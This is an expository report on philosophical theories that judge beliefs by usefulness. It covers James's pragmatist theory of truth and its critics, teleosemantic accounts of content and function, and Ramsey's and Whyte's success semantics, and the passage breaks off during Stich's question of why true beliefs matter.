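# Judging thoughts by their usefulness rather than their truth

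## What it means to judge a thought by its usefulness

People usually judge a thought by whether it is true, but they can also judge it by whether it helps whoever has it to act well, stay alive or bear bad news. The American pragmatists, including William James, used this second standard to explain truth itself. Later philosophers used it to explain what thoughts are about, biologists brought it into the study of perception, and writers on the ethics of belief still argue over whether it can be reasonable to believe a comforting falsehood. Usefulness plays a different part in each of these debates, and treating them as one causes a good deal of confusion.

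Imagine a patient with a serious illness. On the best medical evidence the chance of recovery is 20%. The patient believes that it is 60% and copes better for it, sleeping well and keeping appointments that a more frightened person might miss. Suppose also that coping better has no effect on the illness, so that the chance stays at 20% whatever the patient thinks. (If hope improved the odds, the belief would be partly making itself true, which is a different and messier case.)

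Is anything wrong with the patient's belief? That depends on what one is asking.

Someone who judges a belief by its usefulness might be asking what truth is. On the ordinary view, the patient's belief that the chance of recovery is 60% is false, because the chance is 20%. It would still be false if the patient recovered, since a lucky outcome doesn't change what the chance was. James, however, explained true beliefs as those that work in the long run, and on a crude reading of his theory, a belief that does the patient this much good has some claim to be true.

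Or one might be asking what gives the belief its content. Before anyone can call it false, something has to make it a belief about a 60% chance of recovery, rather than a belief about the weather or just a warm feeling. Some philosophers think that a thought's usefulness determines what it is about.

There is also a causal question about which kinds of thought natural selection, or the training of a machine, tends to produce. Perhaps people who overrated their chances left more descendants than people who judged them correctly. Whether they did is an empirical question, and one could answer it without any view about the nature of truth.

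Finally, there is the question of what the patient ought to believe. Evidentialists hold that only evidence about whether a proposition is true can be a reason to believe it, and here the evidence points to 20%. *The Ethics of False Belief* (Lane, 2010) discusses a strict version from the philosopher Allen Wood, who argues that believing beyond the evidence diminishes our self-respect and corrupts us. Pragmatists about reasons count the patient's better sleep as a reason too. Their view is separate from James's theory of truth, which is also called pragmatist.

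### Content and the possibility of error

To believe something is to take the world to be a certain way, and that way is the content of the belief. The belief's truth condition is what the world has to be like for the belief to be true. The content of the patient's belief is that the chance of recovery is 60%, and the belief is true if and only if the chance is 60%.

Whether a belief is true depends on its content and on the facts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004, revised 2022) illustrates this with the belief that today is sunny. That belief's truth depends on the weather and on the belief being about sunshine. If the same mental state had been a belief that today is hot, it might have been false in the same weather.

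A belief, perception or memory misrepresents when its content does not match how things are. An earlier version of a Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry describes someone who glimpses a piece of crumpled paper in the wind and sees it as a cat slinking down the street. The person's brain state has the content *cat*, but on this occasion it is aimed at the paper, which the philosopher Robert Cummins calls its target. The error is the mismatch between target and content.

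It is surprisingly hard to explain why the content is *cat*. The simplest proposal, the crude causal theory, is that a type of state represents whatever causes states of that type. Cats cause the cat-state, so the cat-state is about cats. But crumpled paper has now caused one too, so by the theory's rule the content becomes *cat or crumpled paper*. Since there was crumpled paper in the street, the theory implies that the state was accurate and nobody made a mistake.

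The philosopher Jerry Fodor pressed this objection, which applies to any apparent error. On the crude theory, whatever causes a thought becomes part of its content, so the thought is never mistaken. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem because the content becomes a list of causes joined by "or". The problem also affects thoughts that involve no mistake. If Mick's stories about his childhood dog remind Scott of his childhood cat, then talk of dogs has caused a thought about a cat. Scott has got nothing wrong, yet on the crude theory his thought is partly about talk of dogs. Similarly, perhaps fear and a cheerful nurse caused the patient's belief in a 60% chance. If causes alone determined content, the belief would correctly represent the fear and the nurse.

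An obvious repair is to count only the causes that operate under normal conditions. But "normal" can't just mean "conditions in which the state is correct", or the explanation is circular. Even with a suitable definition, the repair may not be enough. Rubner (2022), in *Normal-proper functions in the philosophy of mind*, considers a viewer who takes a white surface under a red light for a red surface. The viewer's eyes are working and the surroundings are the usual ones, but the perception is still wrong. The crude theory lacks a sense in which a state is *supposed* to go with one thing and not another, even when it doesn't.

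### Functions, and how a thing can fail at its own

The biological notion of function looks suitable. A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise. Both effects can be useful, since a doctor can diagnose heart disease from an abnormal thump, but only pumping is the heart's function. On the selected-effect account, this is because of the heart's history. Pumping blood helped earlier animals survive and reproduce, which is part of why hearts exist today. The thumping was a by-product of the pumping and did not help those animals survive or reproduce.

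Larry Wright gave the first developed philosophical defence of this kind of account in the 1970s. According to the older Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, he held that the function of X is Z if and only if (i) Z is a consequence of X's being there, and (ii) X is there because it does Z. The first clause makes malfunction hard to understand, because pumping is not a consequence of a heart that cannot pump. The second clause counts too many things as functions. Suppose a man grips a pole, the grip lets electricity run through him, and the current prevents him from letting go. His grip is now there because it lets the current through, so Wright's analysis implies that this is the grip's function. Wright accepted the counterexample and later required the consequence to be, in some sense, a good one.

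Other philosophers dropped the first clause and specified selection as the explanation. In *Functions as Selected Effects*, Neander (1991) says a trait's proper function is the effect for which natural selection selected it. In her full definition, the function is what earlier traits of the same type did that contributed to the ancestors' inclusive fitness (roughly, their success in passing on genes, through relatives as well as offspring) and caused selection of the genotype behind the trait.

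This allows for malfunction because, as the philosopher Justin Garson puts it, whether a trait has a function depends on its history, while its ability to perform the function depends on its current dispositions. *In Defense of Proper Functions* (Millikan 1989) uses failure as its main argument for appealing to history. A diseased heart may be unable to pump, and some can openers will not open a can however hard one forces them, yet they belong in the same categories as working ones. Their present abilities cannot explain why. Mere resemblance cannot either, since a piece of driftwood may look just like an oar. Millikan explicitly draws a parallel with thought, saying that things can fail to fulfil their purposes much as thoughts can be false.

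The main rival account comes from Cummins, who defines a part's function as what it contributes to some capacity of a larger system. Millikan finds this helpful for explaining how systems work. But under Cummins's definition a part must be able to perform its function, so a heart that cannot pump seems to have no pumping function to fail at. Appealing to what hearts usually do would avoid this problem but create another, since most sperm never fertilise an egg, even though that is what sperm are for. A trait can have a function it rarely performs, provided that the rare successes explain why the trait exists.

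Garson argues that selection through trial-and-error learning creates functions, as evolution over many generations does. For example, an infant may learn that a piercing cry brings its father, and so use that cry more than others. If he is right, a habit or a concept can acquire a function within one lifetime. Critics reply that this account is too broad. Hard rocks on a beach outlast soft ones, but nobody thinks that a rock's hardness has the function of resisting erosion. Garson tries to exclude such cases by requiring that the selection take place within a population, though he grants that his earlier wording of the theory created other puzzles.

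Teleosemantic theories use functions of this sort to explain a state's content, and so to say what the state is supposed to represent when it gets things wrong. Here "supposed to" implies only that the trait can fail. A statement about function doesn't imply anything about what anyone ought to do without a further premise, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry reports that defenders of these theories may all agree on this. Garson mentions the conjecture that male jealousy has the biological function of making males wary of cuckoldry. If the conjecture is correct, we learn something about the history of jealousy, but it doesn't give any man a reason to be jealous.

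### Why one answer does not settle the others

Someone can hold that content comes from usefulness and still call the patient's belief false. On a teleosemantic theory, the history of the mechanisms that form and use beliefs determines that the patient believes the chance is 60%. The belief is false because the actual chance is different, and the good night's sleep changes neither the history nor the chance. The theory also doesn't imply that the belief is justified, for the reason just given about functions and oughts.

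Suppose biologists showed that selection favoured overoptimism about illness. This would help explain why the patient believes in a 60% chance, but the chance would still be 20%. It would also mean that the optimism is not a malfunction, since a mechanism can produce a false belief while doing what selection favoured it for. An evidentialist could accept all of this and still say that the patient ought to believe the doctors.

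Conversely, one can think that the patient has good reason to hold the belief without thinking that this makes it true. Pragmatists about reasons can take the ordinary view of truth, and their position is most interesting when they do, because it then recommends some false beliefs. Truth and justification differ even for people who care only about evidence. As Roush (2017) points out, a person can have good evidence for a belief that turns out false. A patient who got the figure of 20% from a horoscope would have a true belief with nothing to support it.

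The questions are connected, though. If truth were just usefulness in the long run, then evidence that a belief works would be evidence that it is true, and an evidentialist could hardly exclude it. Selection and content are also linked. Hearts can be selected for pumping only if some hearts pump, and likewise a state can be selected for indicating cats only if such states have sometimes coincided with cats. A theory that ties content to a function of indicating therefore implies some past successes, but very little about whether any particular belief today is true.

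### Putting a number on usefulness

Decision theorists measure how good an outcome is for an agent by a number, its utility. Game theorists call the number a payoff, and biologists speak of fitness where the good in question is reproductive success. When the outcome is uncertain, the expected utility of an option A is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability:

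EU(A) = p₁u₁ + p₂u₂ + … + pₙuₙ

Give recovery a utility of 100 and non-recovery 0, and let better coping add 10 in either case. The two beliefs then compare as follows:

Believing 20%: 0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 0 = 20  
Believing 60%: 0.2 × 110 + 0.8 × 10 = 30

The hopeful belief comes out ahead by 10. But both lines use the real chance of 0.2. If the patient had used 60% in the second line, the result would have been 70, which greatly overestimates how well things are likely to go. Working out how useful a false belief is requires some accurate beliefs, so the person who holds the false one may be unable to do it accurately.

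The result also depends on what else the patient uses the belief for. A false belief that helps a patient cope can be harmful if the patient also uses it to plan. Suppose the patient is offered a business lease that gains 20 if they recover and loses 20 if they don't. A patient who believes the chance of recovery is 60% expects to gain 4 (0.6 × 20 − 0.4 × 20) and signs. At the real chance of 20%, the lease is worth −12 (0.2 × 20 − 0.8 × 20). The hopeful patient's total falls from 30 to 18, below the 20 of a realist who turns the lease down.

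### Where the nine cases fall

James's example of a lost traveller, who follows a cow-path believing there is a house at the end of it, concerns what truth is. Other examples concern content, meaning what a mental state represents. F. P. Ramsey's example of a chicken that avoids a kind of caterpillar it takes to be poisonous is used to test whether the success of actions can fix the truth condition of a belief. Another question about content is what a frog's eye represents when a small dark thing moves past. Swampman, an exact double of a man that comes into being by accident, is used to test whether content requires a history of selection. Language models are a more realistic case that raises the same issue.

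This report uses simulated foragers to examine whether selection favours accurate perception, and smoke alarms and overconfident competitors to examine whether it favours useful errors. It then turns from evolution to training, using DeepMind's game-playing program MuZero to ask what a machine learns about its world when only reward matters. Language models trained on human approval and test scores extend that question to systems that make statements. The examples of the shipowner, the climber and the bribe address what one ought to believe.

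## James's cow-path and the theory that true beliefs are those that work

In *Pragmatism's Conception of Truth*, the sixth lecture of *Pragmatism* (1907), William James describes a man who is lost in the woods and starving. The man sees what looks like a cow-path, thinks there must be a house at the end of it, follows it and saves his life. James remarks that the thought is useful because the house is useful to the man. If the man were well fed and knew his way, the same thought would be just as correct, but he would have no use for it.

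James accepted the dictionary definition of truth as agreement with reality, but he thought philosophers had failed to explain what agreement is. The popular answer, that a true idea copies its object, works for the face of a clock, which most people can picture with their eyes shut, but works badly for the mechanism, which few people can picture. It is also hard to see what a copy of the spring's elasticity would be. James proposed instead that an idea agrees with a reality when it guides us to that reality or its surroundings, or helps us deal with it better than we would if we disagreed with it. He called this "leading", and he used "verification" to mean the process of being led. The thought of a house leads the man along the path until he sees the house, which fully verifies the thought.

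People check very few of their beliefs this way. They believe Japan exists without going there, and they tell the time by a clock without opening it. James compared truth to a credit system, in which beliefs pass from person to person like banknotes as long as nobody refuses them, though somebody must have done some checking. He also counted a belief as true if someone *could* verify it, so the man's belief could be true even if he collapsed before he reached the house.

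### "Useful because it is true"

James says that we can say of such a belief either "it is useful because it is true" or "it is true because it is useful". He thinks both phrases mean exactly the same thing, because "true" is the name for an idea that starts a process of verification, and "useful" is the name for what the idea does when the process is complete. In the woods, reaching the house both verifies the man's thought and saves him.

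A small change to the story separates a crude reading of James from a careful one. Suppose that there is no house, and the path ends in a clearing where some hunters are camping. They feed him, so his false belief in a house saves his life. On the crude reading, a belief is true if having it turns out well, so this one was true. On the careful reading, a true belief has to lead to the thing it is about, so this one was not true, because it led to hunters rather than a house.

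James endorsed the careful reading in *The Meaning of Truth* (1909), the book in which he answered his critics. He wrote that ideas must lead towards the reality in question "and no other", that the leading must also give satisfaction, and that an idea can be useful in this way only if its object is really there. This last point is hard to reconcile with his claim that the two phrases mean the same, because the house explains why the man's belief saved him, and not the reverse.

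### Expedient in the long run

Much of the trouble came from James's remark that the true is "only the expedient in the way of our thinking". One correspondent told him that expediency just means self-interest, and that pursuing it had landed a number of bank officers in prison. James used the word more broadly, for beliefs that fit both what a person already believes and what experience goes on to show. He ranked our interest in consistency second only to our interest in breathing freely. A scientific theory has to disturb earlier beliefs as little as possible and also lead to something we can check exactly. We choose by taste only when two theories fit everything known equally well.

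He also said he meant expedient "in the long run and on the whole", which excludes beliefs that work only for a time. Ptolemy's Earth-centred astronomy served people for centuries before further experience overturned it. James said we now call it absolutely false, or at most "true within those borders of experience".

The qualification matters for the patient who believes in a 60% chance of recovery when the real chance is 20%, since the belief may go on helping for as long as the patient lives. But if doctors followed a thousand such patients, about 200 would recover, and a belief in 60% would fit that result badly. James can therefore call the belief false if the long run includes other people's experience. If it includes only the patient's own, it is not clear that he can. (Whether the patient may hold the belief anyway is a separate question, closer to the one James took up in *The Will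 to Believe*.)

### Peirce, Dewey and Rorty

Charles Sanders Peirce, James's friend and the founder of pragmatism, was clearer about whose experience counts. He held that truth is the opinion on which everyone who investigated would eventually settle. On his view, there is a house at the end of the path if people who kept investigating would come to agree that there is, regardless of the man's hunger. James came close to this in *The Meaning of Truth*, where he defined "absolute" truth as an ideal set of formulations on which all opinions can be expected to converge in the long run. But he also gave weight to the satisfactions that individuals find in their beliefs along the way. *The pragmatic theory of truth as developed by Peirce, James, and Dewey* (1914), a doctoral thesis from the University of Illinois, traces Peirce's objections to what his would-be disciples had made of his doctrine.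 Peirce eventually renamed his own version "pragmaticism" to distinguish it from theirs.

John Dewey later recast truth as warranted assertibility, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Pragmatic Theory of Truth*. Roughly, the question becomes whether inquiry has entitled us to make a statement, rather than whether the statement matches the world. Hoofprints and a smell of smoke might entitle the lost man to assert that there is a house ahead. But he could be entitled to assert this even if the house had just burned down and the smoke came from the fire. Dewey's defenders can answer that further inquiry would remove the warrant, which brings them back towards Peirce's view.

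Richard Rorty, who helped to revive pragmatism from the 1970s, attacked the idea that thought and language mirror the world. Rasmussen (2024), in *Russell, James, and Rorty*, quotes his remark that truth is only what our peers will, other things being equal, "let us get away with saying". Rorty admitted to alternating between this sort of relativism and minimalism, the view that there is very little to say about truth. His position is far from James's, whose account of leading can explain why the man would still starve if there were no house, even if his friends all agreed that there was one.

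### Useful falsehoods and useless truths

The Cambridge philosopher G. E. Moore replied to James's book in 1908. He granted that many true ideas are useful and that people can verify many of them, but thought James was claiming more. According to *The Cambridge Companion to William James*, Moore took him to hold that all true ideas, and only true ideas, are useful, and likewise that all and only true ideas are verifiable. One useless truth would refute the claim that all true ideas are useful, and one useful falsehood would refute the claim that only true ideas are.

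Useless truths are easy to find, and James gives an example himself. He says that if somebody asks him the time and he answers that he lives at 95 Irving Street, his answer may be true but is no more useful than a false address. He thought such truths were still worth storing, because almost any of them might matter one day. So he did not hold that every truth is useful whenever someone believes it.

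Some truths, however, will never be useful to anyone, because nobody will ever know them. James discusses events early in the Earth's history of which no evidence remains. In a dialogue at the end of *The Meaning of Truth*, his pragmatist agrees that only one account of such an event could be true. James says this is because the event already partly determines what anyone who came to know about it would have to believe. This answers the objection, but it no longer requires a true belief to be useful to anyone. It relies instead on how the belief *would* work if someone had it, which the event itself settles.

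The philosopher Stephen Stich gives an example of a useful falsehood. Harry correctly believes that his flight leaves at 7:45, gets to the airport on time and dies when the plane crashes. If he had believed that it left at 8:45, he would have missed it and lived. Rasmussen defends James by pointing out that James expected useful beliefs to bring consistency and stability, which the false belief would not have done. That seems right as a reading of James, since Harry would have discovered his mistake at the departure gate. But Rasmussen's reply doesn't count saving Harry's life as part of the belief's usefulness, and Moore's objection is decisive against anyone who does.

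### Finding out what pays

Bertrand Russell (1908), in *William James's Conception of Truth*, summed up the theory as the claim that a truth is anything which it pays to believe. To apply this to a belief, we have to find out whether it pays by comparing the consequences of accepting it with those of rejecting it. But "this belief pays" is another belief. If it too is true only when it pays, we need to know whether believing *that* pays, and so on without end. To avoid this regress, a pragmatist must accept that we can know some things about consequences without applying the pragmatic test.

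Russell added that these things are hard to know. He thought it far easier to find out whether popes have always been infallible than whether the effects of thinking them infallible have been good on the whole. Many of the French revolutionaries believed in Rousseau's doctrines, with effects all over Europe. To decide by its effects whether that belief was true, one would have to separate those effects from everything else that happened and then agree on which were good.

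James replied that he had offered good consequences as our motive for calling beliefs true, never as a test to apply before believing anything. He said a person can have this motive without being aware of it. The lost man, for example, thinks about a house and need not think about the benefits of thinking about it.

If the theory explains only what truth is, and not how to recognise it, the regress doesn't start, because a belief can be useful without anyone knowing that it is. Some present-day pragmatists do want to choose beliefs by their usefulness, and they answer the regress by judging each belief against background beliefs that they leave unquestioned for now and question later. This is reasonable, and people who test beliefs by evidence do much the same. But if the background beliefs are false, the person may be badly wrong about what is useful.

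Russell also accused pragmatists of confusing a criterion of truth with its meaning. A library's catalogue is a good criterion of whether it has a certain book, because checking the catalogue is easier than searching the shelves. But when people say that the library has the book, they mean that it is on the shelves, which could be true even if the catalogue omitted it. In the same way, usefulness might be a sign of truth without being what truth is, though Russell doubted that it was even a convenient sign.

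### "Santa Claus exists"

According to Unearned Wisdom's summary of his later *History of Western Philosophy*, Russell argued that James's definition of truth would make "Santa Claus exists" true although there is no Santa Claus. The argument can be spelled out with a child's belief in Santa Claus, which gives pleasure and perhaps improves behaviour in December. If beliefs that work well are true, this belief is true. But it can be true only if Santa Claus exists, and he doesn't. So it is a mistake to say that beliefs that work well are true.

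This argument succeeds against the crude reading. James replied that he had always required more than satisfaction. He wrote in *The Meaning of Truth* that satisfactions are indispensable to truth but insufficient unless the belief also leads to a reality. Without that reality, a pragmatist would call the beliefs false, however satisfying they were. A child who stays awake on Christmas Eve finds a parent with a stocking, so the belief in Santa Claus is false on the careful reading.

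The belief that other people exist is a harder case. Russell observed that it could go on working perfectly even if there were nobody else. No experience would expose the mistake, yet a lonely man wants there to be other people, and learning that the belief was useful would not console him. James's statements imply different answers here. In his reply to Russell, he required that the object, "or sure signs" of it, be findable. The usual signs of other people would be present in this imagined world, so the belief would apparently pass, unless a sure sign is one that could not occur without its object. But his rule about taking the reality away makes the belief false. The second answer is surely right, but it means that two beliefs could work equally well in every experience anyone ever has and still differ in truth.

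Russell also argued that if calling the same belief true just *means* that holding it is useful, then anyone who thinks it useful already thinks it true, which is plainly wrong. James had a good answer. Calling a speech eloquent may mean that it has a certain power over an audience, but the speech need not be about eloquence. Likewise, a belief's truth might consist in how it works without the belief being about how it works.

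James did less well with another example. He believed that Shakespeare wrote the plays that bear his name, but said that a pragmatist critic convinced that Francis Bacon wrote them could see that the workings of James's opinion made it "perfectly true for me" and still think that Shakespeare never wrote them. Russell, in *My Philosophical Development* (1959), called this unintelligible. Either Shakespeare wrote *Hamlet* or he didn't, and nothing that anyone now thinks can affect which. Russell somewhat misreported James as saying that a belief is true if the believer *expects* good consequences from it, but he was right about the example. "True for me" either means only that James holds the opinion, which has no bearing on whether it is true, or means something more, in which case two people who contradict each other can both be right.

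John Kaag, in *Russell vs American philosophers and the attack on truth*, argues that Russell attacked a caricature. This seems partly right, since James insisted in a talk of December 1907 that his account of truth was realistic. But James had also called truth "one species of good" and described the true as whatever proves itself good "in the way of belief", so Russell's crude reading had some basis in James's own words.

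The careful reading avoids most of the objections because it requires the house to be there. Russell still objected that this brings back the ordinary notion of truth. Once pragmatists admit that some things exist and others don't, he argued, they have to distinguish believing in something that exists from believing in something that doesn't, whatever they call the distinction. James has no good answer to this if he is offering a new definition of truth, but he can still claim to have explained how a belief connects a person to the thing it is about, and why people care whether their beliefs are true.

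### Choosing concepts for a purpose

Some present-day pragmatists accept that there is one objective world, but say that usefulness determines how we describe it. Any description uses a language that sorts things into kinds, and different ways of sorting suit different purposes. A hungry walker might use "path" for a way that leads somewhere, while an ecologist might use it for a strip of ground that animals have worn bare. A track cows have made by circling a pond is then a path in the ecologist's sense but not in the walker's. These pragmatists conclude that truth is relative in a sense, because what we can truly say depends on our language, and our purposes give us reason to prefer one language to another.

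The natural reply is that this concerns concepts, not truth. The ecologist and the walker don't disagree about the track, since both can accept that cows wore it bare and that it goes nowhere. Their purposes explain why each uses the word "path" as they do, but once the walker's meaning is fixed, whether this track is a path depends on where it goes.

In *Purpose and Pragmatism*, Yudkowsky (2007) makes a similar point about the puzzle of whether a tree that falls with nobody near makes a sound. People can settle that by agreeing whether "sound" means vibrations in the air or what a listener hears. But if someone needs to know whether the falling tree will set off landmines, agreeing on a definition won't change whether the mines explode. Yudkowsky grants that usefulness for prediction is one of the best indicators of truth, but says that treating it as truth itself is like saying that driving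 to the supermarket is eating chocolate.

A pragmatist can answer that nobody describes the world without some vocabulary, so purposes affect everything we say. They can even seem to affect whether a sentence is true. If a house is 1.1 miles away, "The house is a mile away" may be true enough for a hungry man but false for a surveyor. But the surveyor is making a more exact claim, with a different truth condition, and each claim is true or false depending on where the house is. The speakers' purposes help determine what they are saying, so this is a question about content. F. P. Ramsey tried to answer it by proposing that a belief's truth condition is whatever would make the actions based on it succeed.

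## Ramsey's chicken and truth as the condition for successful action

A chicken that has had unpleasant experiences with a certain kind of caterpillar will stop eating that kind. Ramsey used this chicken as a simple case of judgement in the first half of *Facts and Propositions* (Ramsey and Moore, 1927), a debate with Moore about how to analyse judgements. He suggested that one can say the chicken believes these caterpillars are poisonous and mean only that it avoids them because of those experiences. Avoiding them is useful if they are poisonous, but otherwise the chicken misses a meal without any benefit. Ramsey thought pragmatists might well be right that the chicken's behaviour is a belief about poison because its usefulness depends on whether the caterpillars are poisonous.

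In general, any actions that are useful if and only if *p* might count as a belief that *p*, and the belief is true if *p*. If a farmer moves the chicken to a yard where the caterpillars look the same but are harmless, and the chicken still avoids them, its belief is now false.

James used usefulness to explain what it is for a belief to be true, but Ramsey thought truth needed almost no explanation. He argued that "it is true that Caesar was murdered" means no more than "Caesar was murdered". He thought the hard question was what makes a person's mental state the judgement that Caesar was murdered, and for simple beliefs the answer might be its usefulness. Once a belief has its content, it is true or false in the ordinary way.

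On a view like Ramsey's, the hopeful patient's better sleep doesn't make the belief in recovery true. The better sleep is also weaker evidence of what the patient believes than signing the lease is, because the lease is worth signing only if the chance of recovery is above 50%.

Ramsey applied the idea only to beliefs like the chicken's, and set them aside to discuss beliefs that people express in words. But he thought these also matter mainly for their effects, and he concluded that the meaning of a sentence depends on the actions to which asserting it would lead. "Of this I feel certain, but of nothing more definite," he added. He said he had got his pragmatism from Russell, who was a critic of pragmatism.

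### One desire and two beliefs

In 1990 Jamie Whyte extended Ramsey's remark to all beliefs and called the result success semantics. Nanay (2012), in *Success semantics*, quotes his definition, which amounts to this:

A belief has the truth condition *p* if and only if *p* guarantees that any action the belief and a desire would together cause will fulfil that desire.

An action succeeds, in this sense, when it gets the agent what she wanted from it. She may still be worse off as a result.

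Suppose Mara wants a biscuit and has two belief states, A and B, but we don't yet know what either is about. Together with her desire, they cause her to go to the kitchen and open a blue tin. She gets a biscuit if the tin is in the kitchen and has biscuits in it, so that is the truth condition of A and B taken together. But we still can't tell which of them is about where the tin is and which is about what it contains.

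Simon Blackburn raised this as an objection to Whyte. Beliefs act in groups, and a true belief won't lead to success if the agent's other beliefs are rubbish. The standard reply is to compare the different actions in which a belief plays a part. If Mara just wants to put the tin away, A sends her to the kitchen without any help from B. If someone persuades her that the tin is in the garage, a new state C replaces A, and B now helps to send her there for a biscuit. The conditions for success are then:

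A and B, wanting a biscuit: the tin is in the kitchen and has biscuits in it  
C and B, wanting a biscuit: the tin is in the garage and has biscuits in it  
A alone, wanting to put the tin away: the tin is in the kitchen

A must be the belief that the tin is in the kitchen, and B the belief that it contains biscuits. Nanay compares the procedure to solving simultaneous equations.

Comparing actions also helps with lucky successes. González de Prado Salas (2018), in *Still Unsuccessful*, describes someone who wrongly believes that the four o'clock train leaves at five, but catches it because his watch is an hour fast. Whyte answers that *all* the actions a belief might lead to will succeed only if the belief is true. The man with the fast watch would mislead a friend who asked him when the train left. Similarly, James's lost man might get a meal from hunters by acting on a false belief that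 there is a house, but he would not find a roof if he wanted one.

### What makes a desire a desire for biscuits

Whyte's definition relies on desires being fulfilled, and whether an outcome fulfils a desire depends on what the desire is for. Shojaeenejad (2017) explains in *Success Semantics* that the theory becomes circular if it says Mara's desire is for whatever her actions would bring about if her beliefs were true. It would then use desires to explain what beliefs are about and beliefs to explain what desires are for.

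In 1991 Whyte tried to avoid the circularity by appealing to basic desires. An outcome fulfils a basic desire if it ends the desire and makes the agent more likely to act the same way the next time she has it. The second condition is needed because things other than fulfilment can end a desire. Chandler (2006), in *Whyte on desire fulfilment conditions*, gives the example of a glass of sour milk, which may end a desire for food but won't encourage anyone to drink it again.

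Some desires can't work like this. For example, people want to be cremated, but nobody learns from being cremated. Whyte therefore proposed to start with basic desires, use them to work out what some beliefs are about, and then use those beliefs to work out what the remaining desires are for. Chandler argues that this cannot work, because Whyte's definition mentions *any* desire a belief might combine with. If a belief combines only with basic desires, it cannot help to explain the other desires. If it also combines with other desires, we would need to know what those are for before we could say what the belief is about.

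Shojaeenejad proposes explaining the content of beliefs in levels, starting with beliefs that get their content from the simplest desires alone. These are desires for experiences, such as a chocolatey taste, because a good fake would end a desire for chocolate, and reinforce the search for more, just as well as real chocolate does. This seems to avoid Chandler's objection. But if Mara's simplest desires are for tastes, nothing at the first level distinguishes a belief that there are biscuits in the tin from a belief that there is something in it that tastes like biscuits. Mara can surely tell these thoughts apart, so the higher levels have to explain the difference, and it isn't obvious how they would.

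### Obstacles nobody thought of

Suppose both of Mara's beliefs are true but the lid of the tin has rusted shut, so she doesn't get her biscuit. Robert Brandom argued in 1994 that cases like this undermine success semantics. There is no limit to the things that could go wrong with an action, and people have no beliefs about most of them, so true beliefs don't guarantee success.

Whyte replied that anyone who acts also believes that nothing will get in the way. On this view, Mara did have a false belief. In *Conditionals*, Mellor and Bradley (2022) similarly hold that whether people act depends on whether they think the action will achieve its aim. If that belief and their other beliefs are all true, the action will succeed.

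Nanay objects that Whyte's extra belief doesn't help on either of two readings. If it is a belief people need before they will act, Mara doesn't need it. She only needs *not to believe* that the lid is stuck, which is different from believing that it isn't, and people often try things without being sure that they will work. If we instead define the extra belief as whatever would guarantee success when added to the others, then true beliefs do guarantee success, but only by definition, and we learn nothing about what the other beliefs are about.

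González de Prado Salas thinks that last step is too quick, because comparing actions might still show what each belief contributes. His own objection is that the comparisons may never rule out every condition that isn't part of the belief's content. Someone who believes that the water in a pot is boiling, and uses it to cook pasta, will fail if the pasta is rotten, but could still use the water to set a thermometer to 100°C. Salt in the water would spoil the thermometer reading but not the pasta. Comparing the two actions therefore shows that the belief is not about rotten pasta or salt. But very low air pressure would spoil both actions, as would somebody knocking over the pot. A given person is disposed to do only a limited number of things with boiling water, and if some obstacle would defeat all of them, the theory wrongly makes the absence of that obstacle part of what the person believes.

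This seems a decisive objection to Whyte's definition as it stands. Blackburn avoids part of it by dropping the guarantee of success. He holds that a mental name refers to a thing if, when actions based on the name succeed, they typically do so partly because of something about that thing. A failure caused by a knocked-over pot is then no counterexample. But a full explanation of a successful dinner would mention that nobody knocked over the pot, and González de Prado Salas doubts that there is any principled way to decide how full the explanation should be. Another option is to consider only success in normal circumstances. If a creature's evolutionary history settles which circumstances are normal, this becomes a theory of content based on natural selection, like those philosophers have applied to the frog.

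### Nanay's revision

Nanay's own solution is to stop applying the theory to beliefs and apply it only to the states that directly guide a movement, which he calls pragmatic representations. To pick up an apple, for example, a person has to represent roughly where it is and how big and heavy it is.

Nanay argues that these states are not beliefs, using a demonstration from science museums. People put on goggles that shift everything to the left and try to throw a basketball into a basket. They miss at first but succeed after some practice. When they take the goggles off, they miss again and have to readjust. Nanay points out that they see the basket in front of them throughout the readjustment, and their beliefs about where it is don't change, even though whatever guides the throw does.

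He also no longer requires a correct representation to guarantee success. It only has to make success more likely, regardless of what else is in the agent's mind. If C is the condition under which the representation is correct, then:

P(success | C) > P(success | not C)

If the apple explodes when someone touches it, that is bad luck and doesn't count against the theory. The theory also applies to the chicken, since animals that chase prey or run from predators must have states of this kind.

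But far too many conditions satisfy the inequality. González de Prado Salas shows this with a frog striking at a target, and the same point applies to the apple. Someone reaching for an apple in London is more likely to get it if it is in the Northern Hemisphere than if it isn't. She is also more likely to get it if it is a centimetre to the right of where she is reaching than if it isn't there, because "not there" includes everywhere else in the universe. Yet she represents the apple as being exactly where she reaches. Choosing the condition that raises the probability most doesn't help, because "the apple is there and won't explode" raises it more than "the apple is there", so the content would again include the absence of obstacles. Nanay is probably right that accurate representations of this kind make success more likely, but this doesn't determine what they represent.

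### Beliefs that people hardly act on

Most people who believe that Caesar was murdered will never act on that belief. Whyte's definition allows for this because it covers actions that a belief *would* cause given a suitable desire. Somebody who wanted to win a quiz, for instance, would answer "murdered". But that answer wins if it matches the quizmaster's card, so the theory needs further actions to show that the belief is about Caesar and not about the card.

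Blackburn's version is better here because it treats the parts of a belief separately. People act on many beliefs about murder, and whatever gives the concept its content in those beliefs can give it the same content in a belief about Caesar. Ramsey likewise thought that the meaning of a sentence must result from the meanings of its words. It is harder to see what successful actions could be based on thoughts of Caesar himself, except perhaps those of a historian or a dealer in Roman coins.

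Beliefs that fall short of certainty raise another problem. *Success Semantics and Partial Belief* (2014) gives the example of Ida, who assigns *p* a probability of 0.5. She accepts a bet that pays $500 if *p* is false and costs her nothing otherwise. Whyte's definition, applied to this action, would imply that she believes *p* is false, because that is when she gets the money. Appealing to what Ida would do if she were certain of *p* would require some way to tell which state of certainty has the same content as her half-belief, and content is what the theory was supposed to explain.

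### Stich on why anyone should want true beliefs

In *The Fragmentation of Reason* (1990), Stephen Stich asks why truth should matter to us even if philosophers find the correct theory of content. Such a theory pairs each belief state in a person's head with a condition in the world, and the belief is true if that condition holds. But there are countless other ways to pair them, and each defines a rival to truth, which Stich writes as TRUTH* and so on. Our intuitions favour one pairing, but he thinks we mostly inherited those intuitions without examining them, which leaves open why we should want beliefs that are true rather than TRUE*.

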